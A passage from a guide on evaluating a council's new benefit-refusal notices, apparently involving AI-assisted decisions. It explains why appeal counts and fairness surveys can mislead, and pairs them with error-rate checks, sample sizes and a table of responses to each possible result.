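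**Fewer appeals.** A fall in appeals may mean that people accept the decisions, or that they missed the deadline, gave up or didn't realise they could appeal. The share of appeals that succeed doesn't settle the matter. In this invented example, each letter goes to 1,000 people whom the council has refused, and 100 of the refusals are wrong:

| | Old letter | New letter |
|---|---|---|
| Appeals | 200 | 100 |
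| Decisions reversed | 60 | 30 |
| Share of appeals that succeed | 30% | 30% |
| Wrong refusals that stand | 40 | 70 |

If the number of appeals halves and their success rate stays the same, a manager might see an improvement, even though 30 more people have lost money they were entitled to. Figures on speed can mislead in the same way, because they don't show how many decisions were right. Dong and colleagues quote an Australian agency's report for 2019–20, in which the agency said it had processed 1.3 million claims in 55 days, a volume that would normally take two and a half years. For part of that year, Australia was still running Robodebt, an unlawful scheme that automated the recovery of welfare debts.

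### Checking the decisions as well

Each survey score should therefore have a partner that doesn't depend on anyone's opinion of the letter.

| Survey score | What to set beside it |
|---|---|
| Voice | Share of files in which the officer dealt with the claimant's main point, such as the £5,000 |
| Neutrality | Error rates for different groups, for instance by ethnicity, disability and first language |
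| Respect | Share of promises in the letters, such as a call back, that staff kept |
| Clarity | Share of recipients who can give the reason, what would change the result and the appeal deadline |
| Outcome fairness | Error rate in a random sample of decisions, and reversals on appeal |

The clarity check has to use questions with correct answers, such as "What is the last day you can ask for a review?" In the American court survey, people report whether they know what to do next, but a claimant can be confident about that and still be wrong.

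To measure the error rate, experienced staff should decide a random sample of cases again from the original evidence, without seeing the first result or knowing which letter the claimant got. The sample must include people who never appealed. State and federal teams in the US already do something similar for unemployment claims, reviewing a random sample of decisions every quarter. The old process needs the same check, since Magesh and colleagues cite an estimate that 44% of food stamp refusals in the US are incorrect.

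Differences between groups are the hardest to detect. Using the formula for compliance, a council would need to check about 683 decisions in each group to distinguish an error rate of 10% in one from 15% in the other. A small council that finds no difference in a sample of 80 therefore still knows very little about whether one exists.

### The danger of pacifying people

As a council gets better at making refusals seem fair, it can also get better at persuading people to accept refusals they ought to fight. Fox (1999) made this criticism of much of the research on law and psychology in *Psycholegal Scholarship's Contribution to False Consciousness About Injustice*. Fox used "false consciousness" to mean mistaken beliefs about how far law reduces injustice, including the belief that fair procedures matter more than fair results. MacCoun takes the criticism seriously and calls procedural fairness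 a "double-edged sword". *The limits of procedural justice* adds that reforming how the police behave can distract from the question of when they should use their powers at all.

One reply is that perceived fairness still matters if someone also checks actual fairness. Tyler, Goff and MacCoun (2015), in *The Impact of Psychological Science on Policing in the United States*, describe how debate about American policing moved from what is legal or effective towards what affects public trust. A council can consider legality and effectiveness as well as trust. A claimant whom nobody listened to has a real complaint even if the refusal was correct. Surveys can also reveal faults that aren't recorded in the files, such as an officer who was curt on the phone. Distrust also harms people, because, as Dong and colleagues warn, they may not apply for benefits if they fear being falsely accused of fraud.

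This reply holds only if the check's results take priority over the survey's. The council should therefore commit in advance to withdrawing a notice if wrong refusals rise or fewer people challenge them, even if its fairness scores are high.

The council can also test directly whether its wording pacifies people. Volunteers would read the claimant's evidence and then a refusal, in either the old or the new wording. Half would see a correct refusal, and half would see one that ignores the £5,000. Ideally the new wording would raise the fairness score of the correct refusal and leave the wrong one's score low. If it raised both equally, and fewer readers of the wrong refusal said they would appeal, the wording would be calming people whether or not the council had wronged them. Like the test of wording and disclosure, this test has four groups and needs about 442 people in each to detect a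 difference of 0.4 points between the wording's effects on the two refusals.

None of this fully answers Fox's objection. Checking the files shows whether officers applied the £16,000 limit correctly, but neither the files nor a survey can settle whether the limit is just. A council can still publish how many people the limit excludes and how many of them later lose their homes, so that the people who set the limit have to justify it.

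### What to do about each result

The table assumes that the council sent the old and new notices at random during the same period and checked decisions from both groups.

| Result with the new notice | Likely meaning | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| Process score steady, errors and understanding no worse | The notice works | Keep it, and repeat the checks every few months |
| Process score up, errors up | The wording is hiding worse decisions | Withdraw it and recheck the refusals already sent |
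| Process score down, errors down | Better decisions, worse letter | Keep the new way of deciding and rewrite the letter |
| Process score down only when the letter discloses AI | People dislike or distrust the use of AI | Keep the disclosure, and say more precisely what the officer did |
| Voice score down, other scores steady | People think nobody considered what they said | Check the files for ignored evidence, then ask for comments before deciding |
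| Outcome score down, process score steady | Wrong decisions, or a rule that people can now see more clearly | Check the decisions; if they are right, report the objections to whoever sets the rule |
| Process score up, understanding down | A pleasant letter that leaves people uninformed | Put back the reason, the facts and the deadline |
| Appeals down, errors steady | People are letting wrong refusals stand | Contact people who didn't appeal and make appealing easier |
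| Averages steady, errors up in one group | The average hides unequal treatment | Stop using the AI for that group's cases, find the cause and reopen its refusals |
| No clear difference, wide margin of error | The test was too small | Collect more answers before calling the notice safe |
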